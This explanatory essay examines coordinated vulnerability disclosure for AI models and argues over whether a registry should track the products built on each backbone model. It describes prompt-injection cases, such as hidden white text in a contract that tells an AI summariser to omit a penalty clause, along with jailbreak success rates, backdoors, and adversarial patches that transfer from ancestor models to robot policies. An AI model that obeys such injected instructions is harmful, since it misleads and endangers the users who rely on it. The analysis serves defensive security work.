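# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for AI models and a registry of the products built on them

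## How software flaws are disclosed, and the argument for a registry

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of reporting a software flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishing it once a fix exists or an agreed time has passed. Security researchers and software companies have some thirty years of experience with it. AI products raise a problem that CVD has already met in software that contains other people's software. A company that sells a legal-research assistant often builds it on another organisation's language model, and a trick that makes the model misbehave may also work on the assistant. The company would want to know, but the model's developer may not know the company exists. A registry, meaning a maintained record of products that anyone with access can search by underlying model, would identify such companies. Whether AI needs one depends partly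 on how disclosure works for ordinary software and where it fails.

### One bug, from report to advisory

Suppose a company called Harrow sells an invoicing program that hospitals run on their own servers. A researcher notices that a PDF attachment with a damaged header makes the program execute commands hidden in the file. She is the finder of the bug and, once she writes to Harrow, also its reporter. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists these as separate roles in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* because one person may find a bug and another report it. Harrow is the vendor, and the hospitals are the users, whom CERT/CC calls deployers because they have to install the patch. If Harrow ignores the researcher, or if the case involves many companies, she can bring in a coordinator, a third party such as CERT/CC that passes reports between finders and vendors.

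Harrow has a published disclosure policy, with an address for reports, a list of permitted tests and a promise not to sue researchers who follow the policy. The researcher sends Harrow a description of the flaw and a sample file. Vendors should respond within a set time, such as two to three business days, according to *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the US, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. Harrow's engineers validate the report by opening the file on a test machine, watching the command run and judging how much damage an attacker could do. They then write a patch and let the researcher check it.

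Everyone who knows about the bug keeps it secret until the patch is out. This period is called the embargo, and its length is negotiable. CISA and its partners point out that a long embargo does not necessarily lower the risk, because an attacker may find the same bug independently and each additional person who knows about it could leak it. When the patch is ready, Harrow releases it with an advisory, a notice identifying the flaw, the affected versions and the steps to take. The hospitals then install the patch.

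CERT/CC reduces coordinated disclosure to two questions that each participant keeps asking: what to do with what they know, and "Who else needs to know what, and when?" The case closes when the answers are "nothing" and "nobody". Harrow can easily identify who needs to know because it has a list of the hospitals that bought a licence. Those hospitals have little to do before publication. In CERT/CC's breakdown of the process, deployers receive the advisory, rank the fix against their other work and install it, and only sometimes take part in the coordination. This order suits a bug that the vendor can repair alone.

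### A common name for the bug

A CVE identifier is a serial number that lets different organisations be sure they are writing about the same bug. For example, CVE-2014-0160 identifies Heartbleed, a bug in a widely used encryption library. The CVE Program, a voluntary international effort, publishes a record for each identifier. It authorises organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to assign identifiers to vulnerabilities within a stated scope. Many CNAs are software suppliers that assign identifiers to bugs in their own products. The number of CNAs grew from 23 in 2016 to 502 by the end of March 2026, according to the program's newsletter, *CVE Announce* (2026).

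Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, has the first chance to assign a CVE number. If the bug is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, the program reviews the case and, if it finds a vulnerability, directs another CNA to act. No CNA may refuse a number solely because the product is an AI system, but it must still decide whether the behaviour is a vulnerability.

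How the CVE system treats shared code matters more for a registry. Products that are vulnerable because they contain the same faulty code share one CVE identifier, so one identifier can cover a bug in hundreds of products, but the record needs to name only one of them. The CVE Program asks a CNA that finds a bug in somebody else's component to make a good-faith effort to notify the component's supplier. Its notification rules don't require the CNA to look for other products that use the component, so notice reaches suppliers more reliably than it reaches the makers of those products.

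### When many products share the bug

Harrow's engineers now trace the fault to an open-source library, call it pdfread, that they had copied into their program. Its maintainers have to write the fix, and every company that ships pdfread has to take in the new version, test it and send it to customers. In *Multiparty CVD*, CERT/CC calls this a vertical supply chain. In a horizontal supply chain, several vendors have made the same mistake in their own code, perhaps because they followed the same badly specified protocol, and each must write its own fix. Horizontal cases are rarer but can be very large. CERT/CC identified more than 23,000 Android apps that failed to secure their encrypted connections, and dealt with thousands of vendors. In many of these apps, developers had separately made the same errors.

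AI has both vertical and horizontal cases. A flaw that is copied along with a model is vertical. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common system for reporting AI flaws, draws attention to "universal" flaws, which can affect many general-purpose systems at the same time. These cases look horizontal when the systems' developers trained their models separately. A registry of which product uses which model is useful for vertical cases, but in horizontal ones it would not show a finder which models have the flaw.

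Timing is one problem in disclosing a flaw in a shared component. The maintainers of pdfread will want to announce their patch as soon as it is ready, but attackers can learn from the announcement about a hole in every product that has not yet adopted the patch. CERT/CC reports that coordinators sometimes withhold notice from a vendor they cannot trust to cooperate with the schedule. Each handoff of a fix also adds delay. A fix to a library in an Android phone historically had to pass from the library's developer to Google, then the handset maker, then the network carrier, and each step made it less likely that the phone's owner would get it in time, if at all.

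The other problem is finding every affected vendor. CERT/CC says a coordinator is "almost guaranteed" either to miss some downstream vendor or to keep vendors who are ready waiting for those who are not. It also quotes a 2016 study by Ben Stock, Giancarlo Pellegrino and Christian Rossow of large-scale attempts to warn the operators of vulnerable websites. They concluded that the main obstacle was identifying contact points, and suggested central contact databases or a trusted party responsible for such notices. Their findings support a registry but also give reason for caution, because even when the vulnerable sites were known, it was hard to get warnings to someone who could act.

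### Parts lists and status statements

Software suppliers can partly solve this problem by letting customers match advisories to products themselves. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is an inventory of the components in a product. If Harrow supplies one, a hospital that sees an advisory about pdfread can search its SBOMs and find that the invoicing program contains the library, without waiting for Harrow to notify it. The search works only if the advisory and the SBOM use the same name for the component. Software has a standard naming scheme for products, the Common Platform Enumeration, but *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) found no unified equivalent in machine learning.

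According to NTIA, the US telecommunications agency that did much of the early work on SBOMs, a match in an SBOM is often a false alarm because the component's vulnerability can't be exploited in the finished product. The faulty code may never load, or another protection in the product may block the attack. Suppliers can therefore issue a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, a machine-readable declaration of a product's status for one vulnerability. CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) allows four statuses.

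| Status | Meaning | In the pdfread case |
|---|---|---|
| Affected | The vulnerability affects the product, and the statement must include an action to take | Harrow's version 4: switch off PDF attachments until the patch arrives |
| Not affected | The product needs no remedy | A payroll program that ships pdfread but never opens a PDF |
| Fixed | The listed versions contain a fix | Harrow's version 4.1 |
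| Under investigation | The author has not yet settled the status | A scanner whose maker is still running tests |

A supplier who declares a product "not affected" must give a reason, either in its own words or from a standard list: the component is absent, the faulty code is absent, the product never runs that code, an attacker cannot control that code, or built-in protections prevent exploitation. A missing statement does not show whether a product is affected, because the product may be safe or the supplier may never have checked.

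In April 2026 the CVE Program began a pilot in which six suppliers, including Microsoft, Red Hat and Siemens, could add the status of their own products to the CVE record of someone else's component. Until then the record format had lacked the fields for this, according to the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*. A reader who looks up a bug in the component can now find some of the products that use it. This is close to a registry, with the large difference that an entry appears only after the bug has a CVE number, and only if the supplier chooses to add it. An SBOM lists the parts in a product, but someone who has just found a flaw in a part needs a list of the products that contain it.

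### Backbones and the products built on them

A backbone is a pretrained model on which somebody builds a product. The backbone developer is the organisation that trained and released the model. A downstream product is a product or service that contains or calls the backbone, directly or through another model. The deployer is the organisation that runs or sells the downstream product and can change it. This definition is wider than the one in CERT/CC's list, and includes companies in Harrow's position and some organisations in the hospitals' position.

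A software product usually depends on a library by including a copy of it, but an AI product can depend on a backbone in at least six ways. The effect of a later fix by the backbone's developer depends on which way the product uses. In the table, "weights" are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour.

| Dependence | What the deployer does | After the developer corrects the backbone |
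|---|---|---|
| API call | Sends each request over the network to a model on someone else's servers | The product gets the correction when the host switches models, unless the deployer has fixed on an older version |
| Hosted copy | Runs a copy of the weights on its own or rented machines | The old copy keeps running until the deployer replaces it |
| Fine-tune | Trains a copy further on its own data | The deployer has to repeat the training on the new version |
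| Merge | Combines the weights of several models, for instance by averaging them | The deployer has to redo the merge, and may have several backbones to watch |
| Distillation | Trains a new model to imitate the backbone's outputs | Nothing changes until the deployer trains the new model again |
| Reuse of one component | Takes a part, such as the image encoder that turns pictures into numbers, and builds the rest | The deployer has to swap the part and perhaps retrain what surrounds it |

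These arrangements can be combined. A start-up may call the API of a firm that fine-tuned a merge of two public models, and may know only the firm's name. The chain of models behind a given model is its lineage, and a flaw can enter at any point in it. Even a single developer's model can reach people by several routes. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Claude, which is available through Anthropic's website and API, and inside products such as the code editor Cursor.

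How much a backbone developer knows about its model's deployers depends on how it distributes the model. A company that sells API access has an account for each direct customer, but it may not know what the customer has built or who resells it. A developer that posts weights publicly may not know any of the deployers.

### The argument

The case for a registry has four premises.

1. A backbone's flaw can persist in products built on it.
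2. Deployers can reduce the risk if someone tells them in time.
3. Notice cannot reach deployers whom neither the finder nor the backbone developer can identify.
4. Existing records and duties do not identify them.

Therefore a registry is needed.

A single inherited flaw would prove the premise about persistence as worded, but the argument needs inheritance to be common. If only one product in a hundred inherits a typical flaw, the other ninety-nine deployers receive the false alarms that VEX statements exist to prevent, and they will soon stop reading the warnings. The premise about deployers depends on whether they can do anything useful in response. A warning may add little where the developer can correct the model behind an API for every customer at once, but a deployer with its own fine-tuned copy gets no correction unless it acts.

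The claim that notice cannot reach unidentified deployers is true only of direct notice, which is addressed to a particular deployer. A public advisory can reach people its author has never heard of, and much of software security relies on this. Direct notice matters when the warning has to go out before the flaw is public, when a deployer does not know which backbone its product uses, or when a deployer does not follow advisories. How many deployers fall into these groups is an empirical question. The claim about existing records is also empirical, and it could be false even if no single record is complete, because a coordinator might be able to find most deployers by combining several.

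The four premises, if granted, show only that some deployers will go unwarned. The case for a registry needs two further assumptions. The first is that a registry would be workable, which requires deployers to enter their products and update the entries when they change models, and a coordinator to be able to search the entries without giving attackers a list of targets. The second is that no simpler measure would do the same job. This is far from obvious, because a developer could instead offer a mailing list for security notices, or require in its licence that anyone who passes the model on also passes on the warnings.

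## What counts as a vulnerability in a model

Suppose a lawyer uses the legal-research assistant to summarise a contract sent by the other side in a negotiation. Someone on that side has added white text to the white page, instructing any AI system that reads the file to leave out the penalty clause. The assistant's backbone follows the instruction, and the lawyer relies on the summary and advises her client to sign.

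A flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a violation of its safety, security or use policy. The backbone's tendency to follow instructions in a document is a flaw, and it is also a vulnerability because an attacker can exploit it. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, with or without an attacker. Lawyers create a hazard when they rely on summaries without reading the contract, since the model could miss the clause even without an attack. An incident is an event in which harm occurred or nearly occurred, such as the signing of the contract. A coordinator can warn other firms that share the backbone about its flaw, but the law firm has to deal with the hazard of unread contracts itself.

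Security organisations define a vulnerability in slightly different ways. CERT/CC counts any conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy", and *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) adopts this definition. The CVE Program combines that wording with a narrower test, which is whether an attacker can exploit a weakness in a product and harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Roughly, this means that secrets leak, something changes that should not, or the system stops working. The word "implicit" is important because no developer has written down everything its model should refuse to do.

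### The file, the learned behaviour and the system

A vulnerability can be in the model file itself. The weights are only numbers, but some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can also store instructions for rebuilding a program's data, which run when the file is loaded. An attacker who adds a command to the file can therefore run it on the computer of anyone who loads the model, before the model processes any input. Programmers call this unsafe serialisation (serialisation is the conversion of a program's data into a file). Hugging Face, which hosts a large public collection of models, developed the safetensors format to store weights without executable instructions.

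Disclosure works here much as it did for Harrow, because an engineer can find the command and watch it run. The CVE Program does not count deliberately malicious code as a vulnerability in itself, so a model that someone built to do harm is malware, but a legitimate product that someone has tampered with may qualify.

A vulnerability can also lie in what the model has learned, even when the code is correct. An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered to cause a mistake, such as a stop sign with stickers that make a self-driving car misread it. A backdoor is a response that somebody planted during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trick with the white text works because the model is susceptible to injected instructions, a weakness known as prompt injection. The model receives the lawyer's request and the contract together and cannot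 reliably separate the instructions it should follow from those it should not. Cattell and colleagues point out that a developer may have to retrain the model, change its architecture or redefine its purpose to correct such behaviour.

The system around the model can also be at fault. If an assistant can email any file to any address, an injected instruction can make it send a client's papers to the opposing side. The deployer can remove that permission without changing the model. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) reports that the makers of Cursor patched a bug that let an attacker run arbitrary code through prompt injection. Such attacks need both a model that follows injected instructions and a product that allows the resulting actions to do damage. The model's developer and the deployer could each fix part of the problem, and each has some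 grounds for saying the other is responsible.

### A definition for backbones

Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) try to isolate the model's share of an agent's vulnerability in *Breaking Agent Backbones*. An agent here is a program that calls a model repeatedly and acts on its outputs, for example by running a search or editing a file. They call the model the backbone and write it as *m*, a function that turns a context into an output. The context is everything the model receives at one step, including instructions, documents and earlier messages. The surrounding code, *f*, prepares the first context, carries out the model's requests, builds the next context, decides when to stop and formats the final answer. The whole agent is written *A(m, f)*.

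The agent has an LLM vulnerability (LLM stands for large language model) when an attacker who controls part of the context at step *t* can manipulate the model's output or change the course of the agent's work. In symbols, let *Cₜ* be the ordinary context and *Oₜ = m(Cₜ)* the ordinary output. The attacker inserts an attack *a*, which turns *Cₜ* into a poisoned context *Cₜᵖ(a)*. She has exploited the vulnerability if

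*Oₜᵖ(a) = m(Cₜᵖ(a)) ≠ Oₜ*

that is, if the output differs from the one the model would have produced normally. One of their examples is a coding assistant that reads a file of project rules. The attacker adds a rule telling it to import a certain malicious package, and the code it writes now does so.

Taken literally, the inequality is too broad. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs on the same context can differ with no attacker involved, and a harmless extra sentence in a contract may also change the summary. Bazinska and colleagues deal with this when testing models by specifying the attacker's objective, scoring each output from 0 to 1 for how well it achieves that objective, and running each attack repeatedly.

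Their definition deliberately leaves out several kinds of problem. They class toxic or unreliable answers that no adversary provoked as safety problems rather than security problems. They also exclude faults in the code *f*, although they acknowledge that it matters greatly in practice because it can restrict what the agent may do. A malicious model file doesn't count either, because the definition requires the attacker to act through the context. A backdoor fits only partly, because its trigger arrives in the context but the tampering happened during training.

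*m* and *f* are also harder to separate than the notation suggests, because in practice a call to *m* includes any filters that the model's provider runs before and after it. A deployer that runs its own copy of the weights may not have those filters, so the same backbone can resist an attack in one product and fail in another.

Bazinska and colleagues regard these vulnerabilities more as insecure features than as bugs to patch, because the ability to follow plain-language instructions makes the models both useful and vulnerable. If they are right, an advisory about prompt injection may include only ways to limit the damage, because there may be no fix.

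### A jailbreak that works one time in twenty

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Bazinska and colleagues would count a jailbreak that succeeds in only 5 per cent of attempts as a vulnerability, since bypassing a content policy is among their attack objectives. The low success rate need not deter an attacker. If the attempts are independent, twenty give a 64 per cent chance of at least one success, and sixty give about 95 per cent. But an engineer who tries the reported prompt five times has a 77 per cent chance of seeing no successes, and may close the report because she cannot reproduce it.

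Cattell and colleagues argue that machine-learning models have no clear divide between exploited and unexploited states, and that everybody expects them to make some mistakes. A single spam message that gets through a filter tells the vendor little, and even thousands may only require an update to the training data. But a method for getting any message through is worth reporting. Similarly, a useful report of the jailbreak would include the number of attempts and successes, so that the vendor could test the success rate instead of looking for a single success.

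Severity is even harder to settle. The usual measure, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates eight properties of a vulnerability, including whether an attacker can reach it over a network and how it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. None of the eight measures how often an attack succeeds. Spring and colleagues used CVSS to score a CERT/CC notice, VU#425163, which warns that attackers can force arbitrary mistakes in classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. CVSS scorers have to assume a reasonable worst case, and because a classifier can be part of almost anything, including a car, that case included a crash. The score was the maximum of 10.0, even with no effect on confidentiality.

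Spring and colleagues suspected that CVSS was at fault. Scoring a general-purpose backbone raises the same difficulty, because its developer cannot list all its uses. A deployer knows much more about its own product, so a severity score makes more sense for the product than for the backbone. Some large vendors have devised their own measures. Piao and colleagues found that Microsoft publishes a separate severity table for AI vulnerabilities and that Google assesses impact and probability.

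Naming the affected versions is also difficult, because users of a model behind an API often cannot see which version answered them, and once the developer changes it, outsiders cannot repeat the test. Cattell and colleagues propose that vendors keep the samples from every accepted report and rerun them on later versions, since a behaviour corrected in one version can return in the next. For a jailbreak, someone must also decide how low the success rate has to fall to count as fixed. If retraining lowers it from one in twenty to one in two hundred, neither "affected" nor "fixed" in a VEX statement describes the new version well.

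### Bias, hallucination and intended behaviour

A hiring model that ranks women lower does harm without an attacker, so by the usual definitions it has a flaw but not a vulnerability. Spring and colleagues left fairness out of their analysis because designers do not usually treat it as a security question. Coordinated Flaw Disclosure (CFD), which Cattell and colleagues proposed in 2024, would cover fairness flaws. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. The intent is what the vendor says the model is for, if possible with measurable targets. The scope lists the model's limits and the known problems that the vendor does not expect to fix within a year. Both go into an extended model card, the document that describes a model to its users. If a vendor says in the card that its image generator shows each profession at US demographic rates, users would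 need a large sample of pictures, not just one, to prove the claim false.

Under CFD, a reporter submits sample inputs and outputs and explains how they contradict the card. The vendor first checks that the samples support the claim, then that the behaviour is within scope and against the intent. It can also reject the report on statistical grounds, for instance because the reporter picked unrepresentative samples. The reporter may appeal to an independent panel, which can look at the vendor's confidential data without necessarily showing it to the reporter. The process depends on vendors agreeing to take part.

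A hallucination, a fluent but false statement, would usually count as an expected error under such a card, unless the model falls short of an accuracy the vendor promised. It can become a vulnerability in some products, even if the backbone's developer might see it as a harmless mistake. If a coding assistant keeps inventing the same nonexistent package, an attacker can publish malware under that name and wait for someone to install it.

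CFD is weakest where the vendor calls a behaviour intended, because the vendor writes the card and can avoid most reports by promising little. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's extensive card for Llama 2 with the sparse one for a base model from the French company Mistral, which expected others to fine-tune the model and build it into larger systems. They propose a "common use" clause, under which reports about a use count once it passes some threshold, such as a share of users or a number of deployments, even if the card never mentioned it. Applying the threshold requires knowing how people use the model, and a developer that has posted its weights publicly often does not know.

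A developer can also be honest in publishing a sparse model card. The developer of a bare backbone may warn that it can produce hate speech, while a deployer adds a filter and promises that its product will not. Hate speech from the product is then a flaw, even though it is expected from the backbone. A coordinator who checked only the backbone's card would find nothing to disclose.

### What the CVE Program accepts

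The CVE Program has no separate test for vulnerabilities in AI models. Under its current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, a vulnerability must have a security impact, so a biased or false answer with no security consequence would normally not qualify. A jailbreak probably does not qualify either, because the rules exclude ways around "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation unless the protection is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific fault. The authorities that assign CVE numbers should agree when a supplier acknowledges a vulnerability in its product, but no rule tells them to agree when a supplier says the behaviour is intended. An authority that cannot reach a clear decision should assign a number.

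More specific guidance has been slow to arrive. In January 2025 the CVE Program's AI Working Group was still drafting a position on AI-related vulnerabilities. By October it had shown the program's board a draft playbook that concentrated on prompt injection and on bugs in loading model files. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security vendor Zafran, reports that the group separates prompt injections that only evade detection, which generally don't get a CVE number, from those that produce a familiar weakness such as exposure of personal data, which can get one. That distinction fits the rules, but a vendor's account of the group's early conclusions is weak evidence.

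NVIDIA argues that assigning a CVE number to an individual model is usually a mistake, because the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications around it. This is persuasive for the assistant's email permission, which its deployer can remove, but less so for a backdoor, which is present in every copy of the weights. The CVE rules permit a number for a product that someone has modified to be malicious, and Spring and colleagues thought a trained model was fairly clearly a product that could be given a CVE number.

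The number of identifiers a qualifying flaw gets depends on whether deployers can use the backbone safely. When a product is vulnerable because it relies on another product's functionality, the CVE Program requires a single identifier if there is no secure way to use that functionality, and a separate one for each known vulnerable implementation if there is. Spring and colleagues applied an earlier version of this rule and concluded that the gradient-descent notice deserved a single identifier, since nobody knew a secure way to train a model with gradient descent. Several of them and their CERT/CC colleagues still preferred to treat the flaw as a category of weakness, partly because nobody owns the algorithm.

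Prompt injection is hard to place under this rule, because deployers can limit the damage but cannot remove the susceptibility. An authority that is unsure should issue separate identifiers. One weakness in a backbone could then appear in dozens of CVE records for different products, and perhaps none of them would name the backbone.

According to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’*, OpenAI and Anthropic recently gained temporary authority to assign CVE numbers to bugs that their models find in certain software. This does not settle how to number flaws in the models themselves.

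Spring and colleagues also doubted that CVE numbers alone would get warnings to the right people. No list existed of which products used which algorithms, and makers of proprietary products rarely revealed which ones they used. The researchers thought it possible that nobody would ever match the numbers to running systems.

### What AI vendors accept

A finder often has to deal with a vendor's own policy before any of these definitions matter. Piao and colleagues examined 264 AI vendors drawn from product lists in nine categories published by Gartner, a market-research firm. They looked for disclosure policies on bug bounty platforms, through search engines, on the vendors' websites and in security.txt files (a standard place for websites to give a security contact), and found 168 documents. For the 48 vendors that mentioned AI vulnerabilities, they classified the relevant passages by hand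 and used archived copies to trace changes since 2018.

Of the vendors, 36 per cent had no public reporting channel, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among model providers, 8 per cent had no channel and 48 per cent mentioned AI vulnerabilities. There were so few mentions that the counts are more informative than the percentages.

| Type of problem | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
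|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Piao and colleagues placed 46 vendors in a "proactive" group because they explain how to report AI problems. The label is generous to eight of them, including OpenAI, which offer only a separate, unpaid channel for issues that they mostly do not regard as security vulnerabilities. Another 115 vendors have not updated their policies to address AI. The remaining 103 form a "restrictive" group, but only seven of them explicitly refuse reports about AI. The other 96 have no channel for any kind of report.

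Eight vendors excluded AI problems because reporters had not shown enough impact, which was the most common reason. Seven called the behaviour expected, five said they could not reproduce such problems reliably, four considered the risk low enough to accept, and two said they could not patch the problem. Google added that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. This is a fair reason to exclude a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear at its user, but a weak one if the jailbreak yields instructions for hurting other people. OpenAI wrote that model security issues are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". This may justify refusing a bounty, but it is a poor reason not to tell deployers, who may be able to add a filter or remove a permission.

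A vendor may still accept reports of AI vulnerabilities if its policy doesn't mention them. Cursor's policy didn't, yet the company patched the prompt injection. The sample also favours large vendors, and Piao and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for smaller firms that use off-the-shelf AI components. For applications built on someone else's model, they recommend that the vendor either forward relevant reports to the model's provider or disclose which AI services it uses, because a finder who can't tell which model an application uses may not know where to send the report.

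## When a product inherits a flaw from its backbone

A finder who knows which backbone an application uses can ask which other products may have the same flaw. This question is useful only if a backbone's flaw can persist in products built on it, which is the first premise of the argument for a registry. The premise needs little proof when a product calls a model through an API or runs an unaltered copy of its weights, because the product uses the same model in which the finder saw the flaw. An attacker can exploit the flaw there unless another part of the system prevents it. Persistence is harder to establish for products whose makers have changed the weights.

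### Why fine-tuning can leave a flaw in place

A deployer usually fine-tunes a backbone on far less data, and a narrower range of it, than the backbone's developer used. If a legal-software firm fine-tunes a language model on ten thousand contracts, the model will write differently about contracts. But none of those examples trains it to ignore instructions hidden in a document, so it may well keep obeying them.

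The new task also tends to rely on what the backbone already does. A model encodes information about its input, such as the position of a cup in a photograph, in internal patterns of numbers called representations. A robot picking up the cup needs much the same information as a chatbot describing it, so fine-tuning may leave those representations largely unchanged. An attack that corrupts them in the chatbot may then also corrupt them in the robot.

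In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) looked for signs of this inheritance in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Foundation-Sec, a version of Llama further trained on cybersecurity texts. Both models judged whether scripts in PowerShell, a language for automating Windows computers, were malicious. Fetterman used 293 pairs of scripts, one malicious and one harmless, that contained similar suspicious commands, and disrupted small groups of components in each model to find which mattered. In Foundation-Sec, disrupting four components in a single layer removed about 81 per cent of the average margin in favour of "malicious". Llama relied on the same layer and the same early component, although different parts of the layer mattered most. The security training had reweighted a mechanism already present in Llama.

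Fine-tuning can also remove a flaw, either by design, if the deployer trains the model to resist a known attack, or by accident, if the training is heavy enough to change the old representations. The outcome is hard to predict from the training data alone, so a deployer can't assume that data which removed a flaw from another product will remove it from its own. In *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026), a study of models that search code for vulnerabilities, DeepSeek-R1-32B improved with every fine-tuning dataset, by 9 to 26 percentage points, while Llama 3.1 8B got worse with every one, by up to 49 points. Some of the training also erased models' earlier knowledge of vulnerability types.

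Both studies tracked skills rather than flaws, so they make inheritance plausible without demonstrating it.

### Three robot policies and their ancestors

The most direct test comes from robotics. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Robotics researchers fine-tune such models to produce movements instead, and call the result a vision-language-action model, or a robot policy. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone with only the public vision-language model, which they call the ancestor (the backbone), could interfere with the policies derived from it.

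The attack was a small patch in the robot's camera view, covering 5 per cent of the image at a random position. The researchers prepared it using the ancestor and a set of sample images and instructions, without access to the policy they meant to disrupt. They then measured how often each policy completed its task in LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of ten tasks. Each policy attempted each task 50 times. The attack results are averages over five patches.

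| Policy | Ancestor | Success with no patch | Success with a random patch | Success with a patch built from the ancestor | Further drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Prismatic-7B | 68.75% | 48.98% | 33.20% | 15.8 |
| UniVLA | Prismatic-7B | 93.08% | 67.55% | 45.95% | 21.6 |
| π0.5 | PaliGemma-3B | 96.6% | 94.6% | 93.6% | 1.0 |

The other columns should be read against the one for the random patch, a square of noise. Any patch can make a robot fail simply by hiding part of the scene and adding something unfamiliar to the image. The noise does both without using any information from the ancestor, so only the drop beyond it is evidence of inheritance. OpenVLA lost 35.6 points under the attack and 19.8 under noise; UniVLA lost 47.1 and 25.5. Comparing the attack only with an unobstructed camera would have made the inherited part look more than twice as large as it was. The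 researchers also tried a plain grey patch as a check, which did about as much damage as noise to OpenVLA and less to UniVLA.

Even with this correction, the patch might have been good at disrupting any robot, so Pang and colleagues built patches from two other vision-language models and tried them on OpenVLA. Neither was as effective as the patch built from OpenVLA's own backbone. LLaVA-1.5 contains the same language model as OpenVLA, Llama 2, but a different image encoder. With the LLaVA-1.5 patch, OpenVLA succeeded in 43.78 per cent of attempts, about 5 points below the result for noise. PaliGemma-3B differs from OpenVLA in both parts, and its patch left success at 48.73 per cent, practically the same as noise.

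These results also suggest that the image encoder matters more than the language model for this flaw, so naming a single backbone can mislead. A record that listed OpenVLA only as "built on Llama 2" would have been true, but it would have grouped OpenVLA with LLaVA, whose patch had a third of the effect. However, the researchers tried patches from the wrong ancestors on only one policy, and models like these can differ in more than their listed parts.

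The damage also depended on the task. In OpenVLA's spatial tasks, where the robot has to find an object by its position, the ancestor's patch reduced the success rate to 39.0 per cent, compared with 66.2 per cent with noise. In the long tasks the gap was only 8.3 points. Those tasks can fail for many reasons besides poor vision, and noise had already reduced success to 21.5 per cent, which left less room for a further fall. Patches prepared with images from the simulator worked about as well as those prepared with recordings of real robots. So neither an attacker nor a finder testing a product would need to know what it does.

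### Why one policy escaped

π0.5 descends from a public vision-language model just as the other two do, yet a patch built from that ancestor hardly affected it. Pang and colleagues give two reasons. Its developers updated a large share of PaliGemma's weights in training, which moved its representations away from the ancestor's. It also produces movements differently, starting from a noisy path for the arm and refining it over several steps, which could smooth out a disturbance in the image before it reaches the motors.

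Both reasons are plausible, but the researchers did not test them separately, and some evidence indicates that the smoothing cannot be the whole explanation. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) tested π0, a related policy that generates its movements by the same general method. One type of patch reduced its success on spatial tasks from 95 to 12 per cent. Two other types did much less, and had almost no effect on some groups of tasks. The comparison is loose because the attacker here starts from a publicly released robot policy, which is much more closely related to the product than a general vision-language model is, but refining the movement in steps evidently didn't protect π0 from every patch.

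π0.5 also resisted noise, which cost it only 2 points, so it may simply be hard to disrupt with a patch of any origin. The most damaging patch in its tests came from outside its family. Pang and colleagues took an existing attack that requires full access to a robot policy, prepared it on OpenVLA and tried it on π0.5. Success fell to 87.7 per cent with one set of training images and 82.9 per cent with another, against 93.6 and 93.2 per cent for the strongest ancestor attack in the earlier tests. The methods differ, so this is not a clean comparison of ancestry, but a coordinator who worried only about attacks from π0.5's own lineage would have been looking in the wrong place.

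All the success rates for ancestor patches come from the simulator, and the researchers' real-world evidence is limited to still images. A physical camera adds changing light, movement and blur. Wang and colleagues did run a small trial in which a real arm had to put a toy duck in a bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts without a patch and 5 of 20 with one. When they added a defence that compares the arm's position in the image with its position according to the joint sensors, the arm succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts under attack. The trial shows that a patch can make a physical robot fail, but they had not built the patch from the ancestor alone, so it does not show that the inherited weakness is strong enough to do so.

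The attacker must also know which backbone a product was built on, which gives deployers a reason to conceal it. Three policies are too few to estimate how often flaws persist, particularly as two of them share a backbone.

Language models show a similar tendency. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (Zhe, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports jailbreaks that carry over between merged models with a common backbone. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that jailbreaks transfer significantly better to a fine-tuned model from its own pretrained source than from unrelated models, though some may still fail within a family or succeed outside it.

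### Flaws that the backbone does not have

The PowerShell study gives a reason to doubt that a product is sound just because its backbone has no known flaw. By the usual measure, Foundation-Sec was better than Llama. It classified every script correctly on a set of 74 matched pairs, while Llama classified 95.3 per cent correctly. Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts that the model had caught so that they looked different but did the same thing, for instance by replacing a command with its standard abbreviation.

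| How the script changed | Missed by Foundation-Sec | Missed by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Simple substitutions, such as abbreviations | 6 of 44 | 0 of 44 |
| Commands or text reassembled while the script runs | 4 of 46 | 0 of 46 |
| Changes of capital and small letters | 9 of 63 | 0 of 63 |

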